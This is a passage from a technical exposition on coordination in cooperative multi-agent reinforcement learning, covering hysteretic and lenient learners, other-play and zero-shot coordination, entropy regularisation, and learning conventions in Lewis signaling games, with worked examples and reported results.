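In a game with several steps, r also includes the discounted estimated value of the next state. In the climbing game, Player 1's estimates rise to 11, 7 and 5, the highest payoff each action can bring, so A has the highest estimate. A second rule handles ties by letting an agent change its chosen action only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. In the penalty game, both agents receive their first 10 in the same round and settle on the actions that produced it. Neither switches when the other 10 appears later, because it only equals the first. This method provably finds an optimal policy when rewards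 and transitions are deterministic.

Random rewards mislead agents that judge each action by the highest reward it has ever produced. In a variant of the climbing game by Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko, (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, so it still averages 7. After a single 14, these agents permanently rank B above A, even though (A, A) always gives 11.

**Hysteretic learning** is a compromise that Matignon and colleagues had proposed in 2007. It uses a larger learning rate α for good news and a smaller one β for bad news:

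- if r ≥ Q(a), then Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a));
- if r < Q(a), then Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)).

The update rule is ordinary Q-learning when β = α, and it never lowers an estimate when β = 0. When β is between 0 and α, an estimate hovers where the upward and downward corrections balance. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, player 1's estimates against a random partner in the original climbing game hover around 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. Player 2's hover around 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so both players now rank A first.

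But the method struggles when (B, B) yields 14 or 0. By the same arithmetic, the estimate for a pair that always plays (B, B) stays near 14α/(α + β), which is 12.7 with these learning rates, so the pair never switches to (A, A), which always yields 11. The estimate falls below 11 only if β/α exceeds 3/11, or about 0.27, yet both players rank A above C against a random partner only if β/α is below 1/7, or about 0.14. No fixed ratio meets both conditions, so success depends on whether the agents happen to find (A, A) before they settle on (B, B).

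**Lenient learning** lets the forgiveness fade. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue that a partner's early mistakes say little about how it will eventually play, whereas its later choices say a great deal. In Wei and Luke's version, called LMRL2, every action has its own temperature T(a), which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

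1 − exp(−1/(θT(a)))

where θ controls how long the forgiveness lasts. With θ = 1, this probability is 2% at the start, 39% after the agent has chosen the action about 640 times, and 99% after 1,100 times.

Panait and colleagues traced how agents using this method learn a version of the climbing game in which every reward is random. Both agents first estimate that B is worth 14. They choose it so often that its temperature falls, so they begin to count the rewards of zero and their estimate drops towards 7. They then turn to other actions. A has a higher temperature because they have seldom chosen it, so they still overlook the penalties they receive while learning to coordinate on it. They end up at (A, A) with an accurate estimate of its value.

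The method can fail if the starting estimates are too high, because a forgiving agent then ignores nearly every reward it gets. Wei and Luke found that success in the climbing game dropped quickly once the initial values rose above 10. Agents can also find (A, A) and then lose it if one explores after the other has stopped forgiving. LMRL2 reduces this risk by ending exploration once the average temperature falls below 2.

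Frequency-based heuristics use a different clue. Kapetanakis and Kudenko's FMQ adds a bonus to Q(a) when choosing actions: a constant times the highest reward seen for a, times how often a has brought that reward. Matignon and colleagues developed a variant, recursive FMQ, which values an action at

F(a) · Qmax(a) + (1 − F(a)) · Q(a)

where F(a) is the recent frequency of the highest reward Qmax(a). For a settled pair, (A, A) brings 11 every time and is worth 11. The cell that pays 14 or 0 has a frequency of one half, so it is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5, just low enough for A to win. In the fully random game even (A, A) brings its highest reward of 12 only half the time, and a low frequency no longer separates a random reward from a partner's exploration.

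### How often the corrections work

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at (A, A). The first number in each cell is from Matignon and colleagues, the second from Wei and Luke, and a dash means they did not report that combination. SOoN extends FMQ to games with several states.

| Learner | Climbing game | (B, B) random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 / 17 | – / 18 | – / 18 |
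| Distributed Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28 | – / 39 |
| Hysteretic | 100 / 100 | 82 / 75 | 0 / 26 |
| FMQ | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 39 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 / – | 100 / – | 58 / – |
| SOoN | – / 100 | – / 100 | – / 87 |
| Lenient (LMRL2) | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 90 |

Both teams tuned the learners separately for each game, so these results are closer to the best case than to what a designer would get at the first attempt. Although Wei and Luke ran their learners for 15,000 rounds, at least three times as long as Matignon and colleagues did, the two studies agree closely on the original climbing game. They differ more when rewards are random, as with the 7% and 28% for distributed Q-learning. Any method that discounts low rewards solves the original climbing game, but only those that can also detect random rewards do well in the harder versions.

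The same problem arises in games with more than one step. In a game that Matignon and colleagues took from Boutilier, player 1 first chooses between a safe branch that pays 7 and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and the payoff is 10 if they match and −100 if they don't. Each agent explores in 5% of its choices and uses a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose they have learned to match and an agent values its action at 10. If its partner then explores and picks the other action, that estimate falls to 10 + 0.1 × (−110) = −1, and the safe branch looks better. Ordinary Q-learners ended up with the payoff of 10 in 6% of trials, while distributed and hysteretic learners did so in every trial. When the safe branch paid 14 or 0 at random, hysteretic learners succeeded in 39% of trials and distributed learners in none.

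Transitions between states can also be random. Wei and Luke built a game in which the agents' joint action only changes the odds of reaching the state with the good reward. LMRL2 learned the right policy in 73% of runs and the next-best method, ordinary Q-learning, in 53%.

All of these rates are for two agents that learn by the same rule. Leniency works when both agents are lenient, and for a similar length of time. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner in the original climbing game, the pair succeeded in 27 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,999 for two lenient learners. A lenient learner paired with a distributed Q-learner succeeded in 9,933 runs of the original game, but in only 2 runs of the fully random version.

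### Optimism about joint actions

An independent learner has to guess whether a bad reward came from its partner or from chance. Agents that can see each other's actions don't have to guess, because they can estimate each cell of the payoff matrix separately. Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm's optimal adaptive learning (2002) uses this. Each agent estimates the value of every joint action, then gives a score of 1 to those within a small and shrinking margin of the best and 0 to the rest. The agents then play the game with these scores as payoffs. To choose among the joint actions that score 1, an agent samples a few recent rounds, and roughly, if they fit one of those joint actions, it repeats its part. Wei and Luke note that the method is guaranteed to converge to an optimal equilibrium in cooperative games.

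Pareto Actor-Critic, which Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to neural networks. An actor-critic method trains a policy together with a critic, a second network that estimates how good actions are. The critic takes every agent's actions as input during training, but each agent acts alone afterwards. Agent 1 judges an action by max Q(s, a₁, a₂) over the partner's actions, as if the partner were sure to give the most helpful reply in state s. In an ordinary actor-critic method, agent 1 would instead make an action more likely if it does well against the partner's current policy.

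This is the MaxQ of Claus and Boutilier, and it again gives player 1's actions in the climbing game values of 11, 7 and 5. It handles random rewards better than distributed Q-learning because the critic averages the rewards of each joint action before the agent takes the maximum, so a joint action that yields 14 or 0 with equal probability counts as 7. Christianos and colleagues reported that the method reached the best equilibrium in a range of matrix games. Its assumption about the partner makes sense only where all players agree on the best outcome, as they do in the stag hunt and in common-payoff games. The agent must also take the maximum over all combinations of the other agents' actions, which is manageable with one partner, but the number of combinations grows exponentially as partners are added. Taking the maximum also doesn't, by itself, break a tie between two equally good equilibria.

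### What persists in deep multi-agent learning

Neural networks let agents handle far more states than a table of estimates can, but the averages in the climbing game still favor C. Value decomposition, a popular family of methods, trains one value for the whole team and builds it from a separate value for each agent, so that the agents can later act on their own. In the simplest version, the team value is a sum, Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂). If the agents visit all nine cells of the climbing game equally often, the best least-squares fit ranks each player's actions by their averages in the earlier table. The fitted sum is 8.8 for (C, C), which is worth 5, and −9.2 for (A, A), which is worth 11. The agents therefore still choose C, even though they train together with full information about each other's actions.

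Later methods loosen the restriction. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including QMIX, which uses a more flexible network to combine the agents' values, and a weighted version of QMIX that gives more weight to the better joint actions during training. This weighting is related to hysteretic and lenient learning, but it applies to the team's value instead of each agent's own.

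Optimism still hurts these systems, even when the game has no random rewards. A network's estimates always contain some error, and an agent that looks for the highest estimate tends to find one that is too high. Li and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then for N agents with m actions each the expected overestimate is at most σ√(2N ln m). For two agents with ten actions each, the bound is about 3σ. These errors mislead a deep learner in the same way that the lucky 14 misled distributed Q-learning.

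One remedy replaces the single highest value with a weighted average over joint actions in which at most one agent departs from the choice that looks best. Departures that have similar effects get more weight. Adding this to QMIX raised the final win rate from 76% to 98% in one scenario based on the video game StarCraft II and from 38% to 76% in another. The gains were smaller when the units and starting positions varied at random.

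This remedy conflicts somewhat with the earlier ones, because lone departures are what make a shadowed equilibrium look bad. If the climbing game were the last stage of a longer task, an unweighted average around (A, A) would value that stage at −6.3, even for a pair that would go on to earn 11. Similarity weights reduce the effect, and Li and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the original algorithms in the matrix games they tried. But they were testing for overestimation, and their results don't show how well the method would handle severe penalties for mismatching.

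Non-stationarity also remains, even with a larger network. Treating the partner as part of the environment works only while the partner's policy stays fixed, but Garrido-Merchán points out that people often use this shortcut to justify training runs in which every agent is changing at once.

Agents that can read the rules and each other's plans now have little difficulty with the matrix games. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's language model o4-mini writes each agent's policy as a short program. It reads the partner's program, writes one in response, and revises it after seeing error messages and the results of play. The two agents take turns, and at the end the procedure keeps the pair of programs that earned the most. The agents reached the payoff of 11 in the climbing game immediately and a payoff of 10 in the penalty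 game after one update.

Unlike an agent that learns by trial and error, the model has a description of the game. It never has to infer an action's value from a partner's random experiments, so relative overgeneralisation cannot start. Replying to the partner's program cannot fully explain the model's success either. An agent that only gave the best reply to a partner fixed on C would take the same route through 6 to 7, so either the first programs already favoured A or the model looked for the best cell in the matrix. The same procedure was much less stable in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Average scores fluctuated from one update to the next and fell towards the end of training.

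## Equally good equilibria and agents trained apart

Better learning methods can raise a pair's payoff in the climbing game from 7 to 11, but they do not help agents from separate training runs choose the same one of two equally good equilibria. The difference between the agents' payoffs in self-play and cross-play measures how much payoff they lose as a result.

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected total reward when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Suppose training run A produces the policies A₁ and A₂, and run B produces B₁ and B₂. The two kinds of score are

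- self-play of run A: J(A₁, A₂);
- cross-play between runs A and B: ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

Researchers average self-play scores over many runs and cross-play scores over many pairs of runs. The difference between the averages is the self-play–cross-play gap, which measures how much agents depend on habits they share only with their training partners.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the gap with this game:

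| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A run that maximises the self-play score ends at (A, A) or (B, B). If half of the runs end at each, the average self-play score is 2 and the average cross-play score is 0. Agents that always choose C score 1 with any partner. A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores does not guarantee a high score, since agents that choose at random also have no gap but average only 0.56.

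### Strangers who play more than once

Strangers who play repeatedly and observe each other's moves can use the history of play to coordinate. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) characterised optimal strategies for certain repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences. If the players have no shared names for the levers, they cannot plan to "both pull A", so their strategies must give equal probability to levers that the history of play does not tell apart. If nothing distinguishes the players from each other, they cannot plan for one to stay and the other to switch, so both must follow the same rule.

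With two identical levers, the players match in the first round with probability ½. After a mismatch, exactly one of them must switch levers, which happens with probability ½ at best when both follow the same rule. Under the best such rule, their chance is ½ in every round until they match, so the first match comes in round 2 on average.

With three levers, the first-round chance drops to ⅓. But a mismatch now leaves exactly one lever that nobody has touched, and both players can identify it without a name. They both pull it in round 2 and are certain to match. The average is

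⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 = 5/3 rounds,

so the extra lever speeds up coordination although it makes the first attempt less likely to succeed. With ten levers, a mismatched pair can ignore the eight untouched ones and treat the two it has pulled as a two-lever game. That takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 rounds on average.

Haller and Crawford describe such events as precedents that serve as focal points. Players without a shared label create one by playing. In some of their examples, a precedent is so valuable that players sometimes begin with a dominated action, one that is worse than another whatever the partner does, hoping to create a useful precedent.

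### When both players must use the same strategy

Following the same rule lowers the payoff when the task calls for different actions. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The taxis score 2 if they split up and 1 if they both drive the same way. If each goes home with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when p = ½, while taxis that could agree on who goes where would score 2.

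A single taxi can't improve on this compromise by abandoning the common strategy, because home and work both average 1.5 against a partner who tosses a coin. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If players with interchangeable roles share a payoff and use the same strategy, and no small change to that common strategy raises the payoff, that strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

For two players, the proof takes one line of algebra. Let U(s, s) be the payoff when both use strategy s, and suppose that one player could gain g > 0 by switching to some action a. Now let both players shift a small probability ε to a. The payoff becomes

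(1 − ε)² U(s, s) + 2ε(1 − ε) U(a, s) + ε² U(a, a),

which differs from U(s, s) by 2εg plus terms of order ε². For small enough ε this is an improvement, so s was not a local optimum after all.

The converse is false. In the two-lever game, choosing by coin toss is an equilibrium, but it is the worst common strategy, since the chance of matching, p² + (1 − p)², is lowest at p = ½. Both players could do better by favouring the same lever, but they have no way to specify which one.

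The theorem matters for training because designers often give all agents one shared network. Once training reaches a local optimum, retraining a single agent cannot raise the payoff, but retraining two at once can, which makes some of these equilibria fragile. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to choose home, the other does strictly better by choosing work. Two owners who each retune their own taxi might find a useful division of labour, or both might shift the same way and get a payoff of 1.

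Emmons and colleagues show that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal common strategy is stable under small joint changes if and only if it is not randomised. To see how often this condition fails, they generated symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions. In games with random payoffs, the best common strategy they found was randomised, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. They found no randomised best common strategies in games where the highest payoffs always went to players who chose the same action.

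### Other-play

Agents that meet only once cannot create a precedent. Hu and colleagues call the task these agents face zero-shot coordination. Several designers agree on a general learning rule, but they cannot share names for the game's actions or states. Each designer applies the rule separately to a game that nobody knew in advance, and their agents then play together without further learning. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic situations.

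Their proposed rule, other-play, relies on symmetries. A symmetry φ relabels the states, actions and observations of a Dec-POMDP so that all transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards stay the same. If a robot must reach the centre of a square room, turning the map upside down is a symmetry as long as "up" and "down" also trade places. Applied to a policy, φ gives the policy φ(π) that does the same thing under the new labels:

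φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(h)) = π(a | h)

for every action a and history h.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play draws φ at random from the set Φ of all symmetries and maximises

E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

At the start of every episode, the program randomly relabels the game for each agent separately, so each agent trains with a partner that may have broken the symmetries differently.

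This objective equals the expected payoff when both players relabel their policies independently. The proof has two steps.

1. Relabelling both policies in the same way changes nothing, because the game is the same under the new labels. So J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁φ₂(π₂)) for any φ₁, and this remains true after averaging over φ₁.
2. For a fixed φ₁, the combination φ₁φ₂ runs through every symmetry exactly once as φ₂ does. It is therefore just another uniform draw from Φ, independent of φ₁.

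Other-play picks the joint policy (π₁, π₂) that maximizes E J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)). Each player i independently draws a symmetry φᵢ once, at the start, and follows the relabelled policy φᵢ(πᵢ) throughout.

Suppose one of the ten identical levers now pays 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play always settles on one of the nine that pay 1, but two agents trained separately this way match with probability 1/9 and average 0.11. The game's symmetries permute those nine levers but leave the odd one fixed, so other-play chooses the odd lever and earns 0.9. It would still choose that lever if it paid only 0.12, because the lever is unique. Hu and colleagues trained 30 agents of each kind and found this pattern.

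The odd lever is the right choice only if the partner reasons the same way. A partner trained by self-play never pulls it, so with such a partner, an agent does better by pulling one of the other nine at random. Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule for all designers to adopt, and that no designer would gain by being the only one to switch.

They also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Permuting the five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives 120 symmetries. They added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game, with and without an extra training task of predicting whether a card was playable. Each row of the table covers twelve agents with various network designs.

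| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, even though the cross-play scores differ. Card prediction helped cross-play more than other-play did, although it doesn't directly address symmetries, so colour conventions can't have been the only problem. Other-play also allows conventions that don't depend on which colour is which. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and permuting the colours doesn't change this convention.

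### Ties between other-play's own solutions

The argument that other-play is optimal relies on its objective having a single best policy. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that there can be more than one. They first formalized the setting as a label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same game and applies the learning rule to it. One agent from each designer then plays the original game, with its policy translated back to the original labels. The best rule is the one with the highest expected payoff when everyone uses it.

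Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A match pays 1, a mismatch costs 1, and the players see each other's first pull before the second. Both must toss a coin in round 1, and again in round 2 if they missed. If they matched, they can both repeat the lever or both switch to the other one. Either policy earns

½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 0.5.

No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so both policies are optimal under other-play, and separate training runs may learn either. When an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, a match in round 1 guarantees a mismatch in round 2, and their expected payoff is −0.5.

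The earlier calculations for repeated games assumed that players who had matched would choose the same lever again. Most people would, but with two levers, always switching after a match works just as well if both players do it. Goyal and Janssen examined Haller and Crawford's account and asked how far learning by perfectly rational players can ensure coordination. The players in the two-lever example agree on the payoffs and make no mistakes, but they still need to agree on what a precedent implies.

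Adding a third lever breaks the tie between repeating and switching. After a match on one lever, "switch" could mean either of the other two, which the players cannot tell apart, so only repeating guarantees another match. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) points out that other-play is optimal in this three-lever game. If a match pays 1 and a mismatch 0, the pair expects to earn ⅓ in the first round and 1 in the second.

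Treutlein and colleagues repaired other-play by adding a tie-breaking function that ranks the optimal policies without referring to labels. One such function could prefer the policy whose actions are more strongly correlated over time, which favours repeating actions. In their experiments, a preliminary step replaced the labels in each history of play with a standard form, and a neural network with random but fixed weights then assigned the history a number. Each designer trained up to 32 policies and kept the one with the highest average number. Cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal in the label-free problem.

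They nevertheless considered this an unsatisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination, because agreeing on an arbitrary network is much like agreeing on an arbitrary lever. In some games, the optimal policies also seem arbitrary. Suppose player 1 has an extra task in a third round that is unrelated to the levers but makes the players distinguishable. Other-play will then use this difference to decide which player should switch after a mismatch. There are two ways to assign these roles, and if the players choose different assignments, both switch or both stay. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer a policy that tosses coins again, but no optimal solution to the label-free problem can learn it, because it scores lower than either assignment of roles.

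### Could the designers just agree on a policy?

If designers who can agree on a learning rule had only a single known game to prepare for, they could also agree on what their agents should do. They could write "pull the leftmost lever" in an email and would not need other-play. But Hu and colleagues specify that the designers must choose their rule before they know the games, so they cannot list policies in advance.

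This reply works against a list of policies, but not against every arbitrary agreement. Designers could agree to run the same program with the same random seed on whatever game comes up. If they also describe each game in exactly the same way, they will get identical policies every time. The agreement to play the alphabetically first winning combination is a special case of this. Withholding common labels rules out this kind of agreement, but the tie-breaking network shows that a shared arbitrary choice can still settle ties in games nobody has seen yet.

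The problem is hard because the designers are limited in what they can share, and the unknown game is only one part of that limit. Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers may agree on high-level ideas but not on seeds, parameters or code, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Their proposal still describes a plausible situation, in which rival firms read the same published method and each build their own version.

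Most experiments set an easier test than this, since the agents in cross-play usually come from one program run with different seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shortcut makes other-play look better than it is. They created 22 implementations by varying details such as the network design, the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the discount factor. They trained eight agents with each implementation on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Eleven implementations averaged below 5 in self-play, and the team discarded them as incompetent.

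Among the other eleven implementations, agents averaged 4.89 in cross-play with agents from the same implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with agents from different ones (4.75 to 4.94). Every remaining implementation averaged at least 5 in self-play, so training with different seeds may lower scores slightly, but using different code doesn't seem to lower them further.

The test covers one game, one coordination method and one learning algorithm. It also varies details that a single team chose, whereas independent teams might interpret the published method differently. For example, a firm that overlooked a symmetry would train for a different objective, and changing the learning rate does not reproduce that kind of error.

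### Finding symmetries that nobody has listed

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which may be hard to compile for a large game. Muglich and colleagues therefore look for relabellings that preserve good scores, even if they change the game. Suppose two players earn 1 immediately if both choose action 0, or 1 a step later if both choose action 1. Swapping the actions is not a symmetry of the game, because the actions lead to different states and the reward arrives at different times. But both conventions earn the same total, and strangers have no more reason to expect one than the other. Muglich and colleagues call such a swap an expected return symmetry, which they define as a relabelling that turns every optimal policy, among policies that keep exploring in a certain way, into another optimal one.

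Each designer trains a few agents by self-play and then searches for relabellings under which those agents still score well. Other-play then uses these relabellings in place of the true symmetries. In Hanabi, agents trained with independent PPO, a standard method, averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Adding other-play with all 120 colour permutations raised this to 8.61, and using 11 learned relabellings instead raised it to 21.64. Self-play scores stayed close to 24 in all three cases.

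The method was less successful in Overcooked V2, a game in which agents cook and deliver dishes together. The average cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap narrowed mostly because agents got worse with their own partners. Learned relabellings also cannot decide between repeating and switching in the two-lever game, because the search covers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations.

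### Making the agents more random

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change could be more effective in Hanabi. Designers often give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they keep exploring. Unpredictability is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p log p over the probabilities p of an agent's actions. A coefficient α sets the size of the bonus. When training converges, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected return given how both agents currently play. This is the log-linear learning formula with β = 1/α.

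In the two-lever game, where a match pays 1, a settled pair therefore satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/α)),

and the same equation with p and q exchanged. At α = 0.25 there are three solutions. Both players pull the first lever with probability 0.98, or with probability 0.02, or with probability 0.5. The first two are incompatible conventions. Once α reaches 0.5, only the coin toss remains, and every training run ends there.

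Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training can settle on only one policy, wherever it starts, and that policy respects all of the game's symmetries. Agents from different runs are then fully compatible, and nobody has to list the symmetries. The theorem covers agents that store a separate set of probabilities for every history and follow the exact gradient. An earlier version also covered training with noisy gradient estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now state that result as a conjecture.

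Compatible agents may play badly if they are nearly random. To avoid this, one can train with a high α and then have each agent always take its most probable action. In the three-action game at the start of this section, the threshold for α lies between 1.0 and 1.2. At α = 1.2, agents choose C only about 44% of the time, but they choose A and B less often, so taking the most probable action means they always choose C and earn 1.

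In two-player Hanabi, IPPO with α = 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With α = 0.05, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45. The previous best cross-play score was 24.30, from a variant of off-belief learning, a method designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. So, at least in this game, a large part of the gap between self-play and cross-play that had motivated specialised methods came from designers keeping α low.

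High entropy doesn't always produce a useful policy. In Treutlein and colleagues' two-round game, the only solution above the threshold is to toss coins even after a match. This prevents clashes between repeaters and switchers, but the pair's expected payoff is 0 instead of the 0.5 it could earn by agreeing on either policy.

Forkel and colleagues give another example in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess adds 10 to the payoff, and a wrong one subtracts 10. Alice can send one of two signals with no preset meaning, show Bob the animal for a fixed deduction, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Signals work only for pairs that share a code, so strangers do best if Alice shows the animal. When the deduction is 3, agents trained with high entropy learn to do this and get 7. When it is 8, showing the animal would still give them 2, but they end the game and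 get 1. Bob acts too randomly during training to make good use of what he sees, so Alice never learns that showing him the animal is better than ending the game. In Yokai, the gap closed only when α was so high that agents could hardly learn the game.

### Looking where the partner looks

Removing arbitrary conventions does not help when every option is equally good and nothing has happened yet to single one out. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. The agents point at cards for seven steps, then choose privately. Colours and positions differ between the agents' views, so the agents cannot use either to identify a card. Agents trained with other-play matched at the chance rate of one in five, and so did agents trained with high entropy,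 at every value of α tested.

Their own method, MATE, adds two things to other-play. Each agent sees where its partner's network was directing its visual attention one step earlier, and an extra training objective rewards agents for attending to the objects their partner is about to attend to. Agents trained this way matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Agents that shared attention without the extra objective matched only at chance. Without other-play, agents again matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance in cross-play.

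The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods. Agents without the attention channel could not see what their partner was pointing at, so no training method could have helped strangers do better than chance. A better comparison is with two strangers who can see each other's pointing. With the precedent method for repeated levers, they would fail only if they missed at first and then lost seven coin tosses in a row, so they would match more than 99% of the time. MATE learns a useful way to create precedents from images, but it still falls well short of that rate.

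In a foraging game where two agents must collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.23 for IPPO. Its lead was smaller in Overcooked V2, where it averaged 132 in cross-play, against 125 for the best high-entropy setting and 117 for other-play, and the standard errors of those two averages were 14 and 11. The agents' fields of view overlapped about two thirds of the time, but even then they shared only about 11 of the 50 cells in each view, which limited how much shared attention could help. The method also needs a detector to pick out the relevant objects during training, so the designers must already agree on which objects matter.

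## Private observations and the conventions that convey them

A player who sees something its partner cannot may be able to convey it through its actions, but only if both players attach the same meaning to those actions. The pair therefore has to select a code as well as a plan, and usually many codes would work.

The standard example comes from David Lewis's *Convention*. A sender observes which of n equally likely states the world is in and sends one of n signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of n acts. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the outset, and the choice of signal does not directly affect payoffs.

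In a perfect code, the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver decodes every signal correctly. The first state can have any of the n signals, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, which makes n! perfect codes, or 40,320 for eight states. Each has a payoff of 1, the highest possible, so each is an equilibrium. But if the two players pick their codes separately and at random, the receiver decodes a signal correctly with probability 1/n, which is no better than guessing without a signal.

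In some equilibria, the signals convey no information. If the receiver ignores the signals, the sender gains nothing by making them informative, and if the sender signals the same way in every state, the receiver gains nothing by reading them. Game theorists call this babbling, and it also has a payoff of 1/n. With three or more states, there are also partial pooling equilibria, in which some states share a signal and others have their own.

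### Learning a code by trial and error

Very simple learners can find a perfect code. In urn learning, the sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has one for each signal. Every urn starts with one ball for each available choice. A player draws a ball from the relevant urn, makes that choice and puts the ball back. If the pair succeeds, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn; otherwise they change nothing.

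With two states and signals A and B, the pair succeeds half the time at first. Suppose its first success comes when the sender signals A in state 1. The sender now chooses A in state 1 with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers A with act 1 with probability 2/3. In state 2, A now works a third of the time, while B still works half the time, so the sender is more likely to earn a reward for B. One chance success therefore favours the same code in both states, with A for state 1 and B for state 2, and raises the overall chance of success from 0.5 to 0.514.

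Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that this tilt keeps growing. With two equally likely states, the pair's success rate approaches 1 with probability 1, and each of the two codes emerges with probability ½. Their proof tracks the shares of the sender's balls, where x₁A is the share that stands for "signal A in state 1" and so on. The quantity

Q = x₁A x₂B − x₁B x₂A

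is zero exactly when the sender signals in the same way in both states. Whenever Q is positive, the average update increases it, and whenever Q is negative, the average update decreases it further. Babbling is therefore unstable, and the randomness of the draws is enough to push the pair away from it.

Success can still take a long time. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times. After a million rounds, three pairs were still succeeding in less than 80% of rounds, although all three eventually learned to signal successfully.

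With more states, some pairs never approach a perfect code. After a million rounds, 9.6% of Barrett's runs with three states had failed to do so, as had 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. More time hardly helps, since with four states the failure rate was 23.2% after 100,000 rounds and still 19% in a smaller set of runs that lasted 100 million rounds.

One of the failed runs with three states shows how a pair gets stuck. The sender used two signals for state A, one 56% of the time and the other 44%, and used the third signal for both B and C. The receiver answered the first two signals with act A, and the third with act B 62% of the time and act C 38%. The pair succeeded in two thirds of rounds. To fix the code, the sender would have to reserve one of A's two signals for state C, and the receiver would have to answer it with act C. As in the climbing game, either player would do worse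 by changing alone. In state C, the sender would be replacing a signal that works 38% of the time with one that never works, and the receiver would be misreading a signal that still means A.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that such failures can be permanent in urn learning. For any number of states and signals, the pair's expected payoff rises on average. But the pair has a positive probability of ending up at any code in which every state has a signal, every signal is used, and no state with several signals shares any of them with another state. Barrett's stuck code meets these conditions.

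Extra signals make such traps rarer, because an extra signal can come to represent a state that has no signal of its own. In sets of 200 runs with three states, the failure rate fell from 12% with three signals to 1.5% with four and zero with five. The traps are more common when the states are not equally likely. The table gives Barrett's results for three states, two of which are always equally likely.

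| Probability of the commonest state | Runs out of 100 that reached a perfect code |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 92 |
| 0.4 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, 63 pairs reached a success rate of 0.9, and the other 37 stayed at 0.8, the rate the receiver could have earned by ignoring the signals and always choosing the act for the most common state. That state comes up so often that its act can fill the receiver's urns before the acts for rarer states have earned many rewards. Skyrms notes in *Signals* that unequal probabilities can also lead to codes that convey nothing in models where populations evolve instead of individuals learning.

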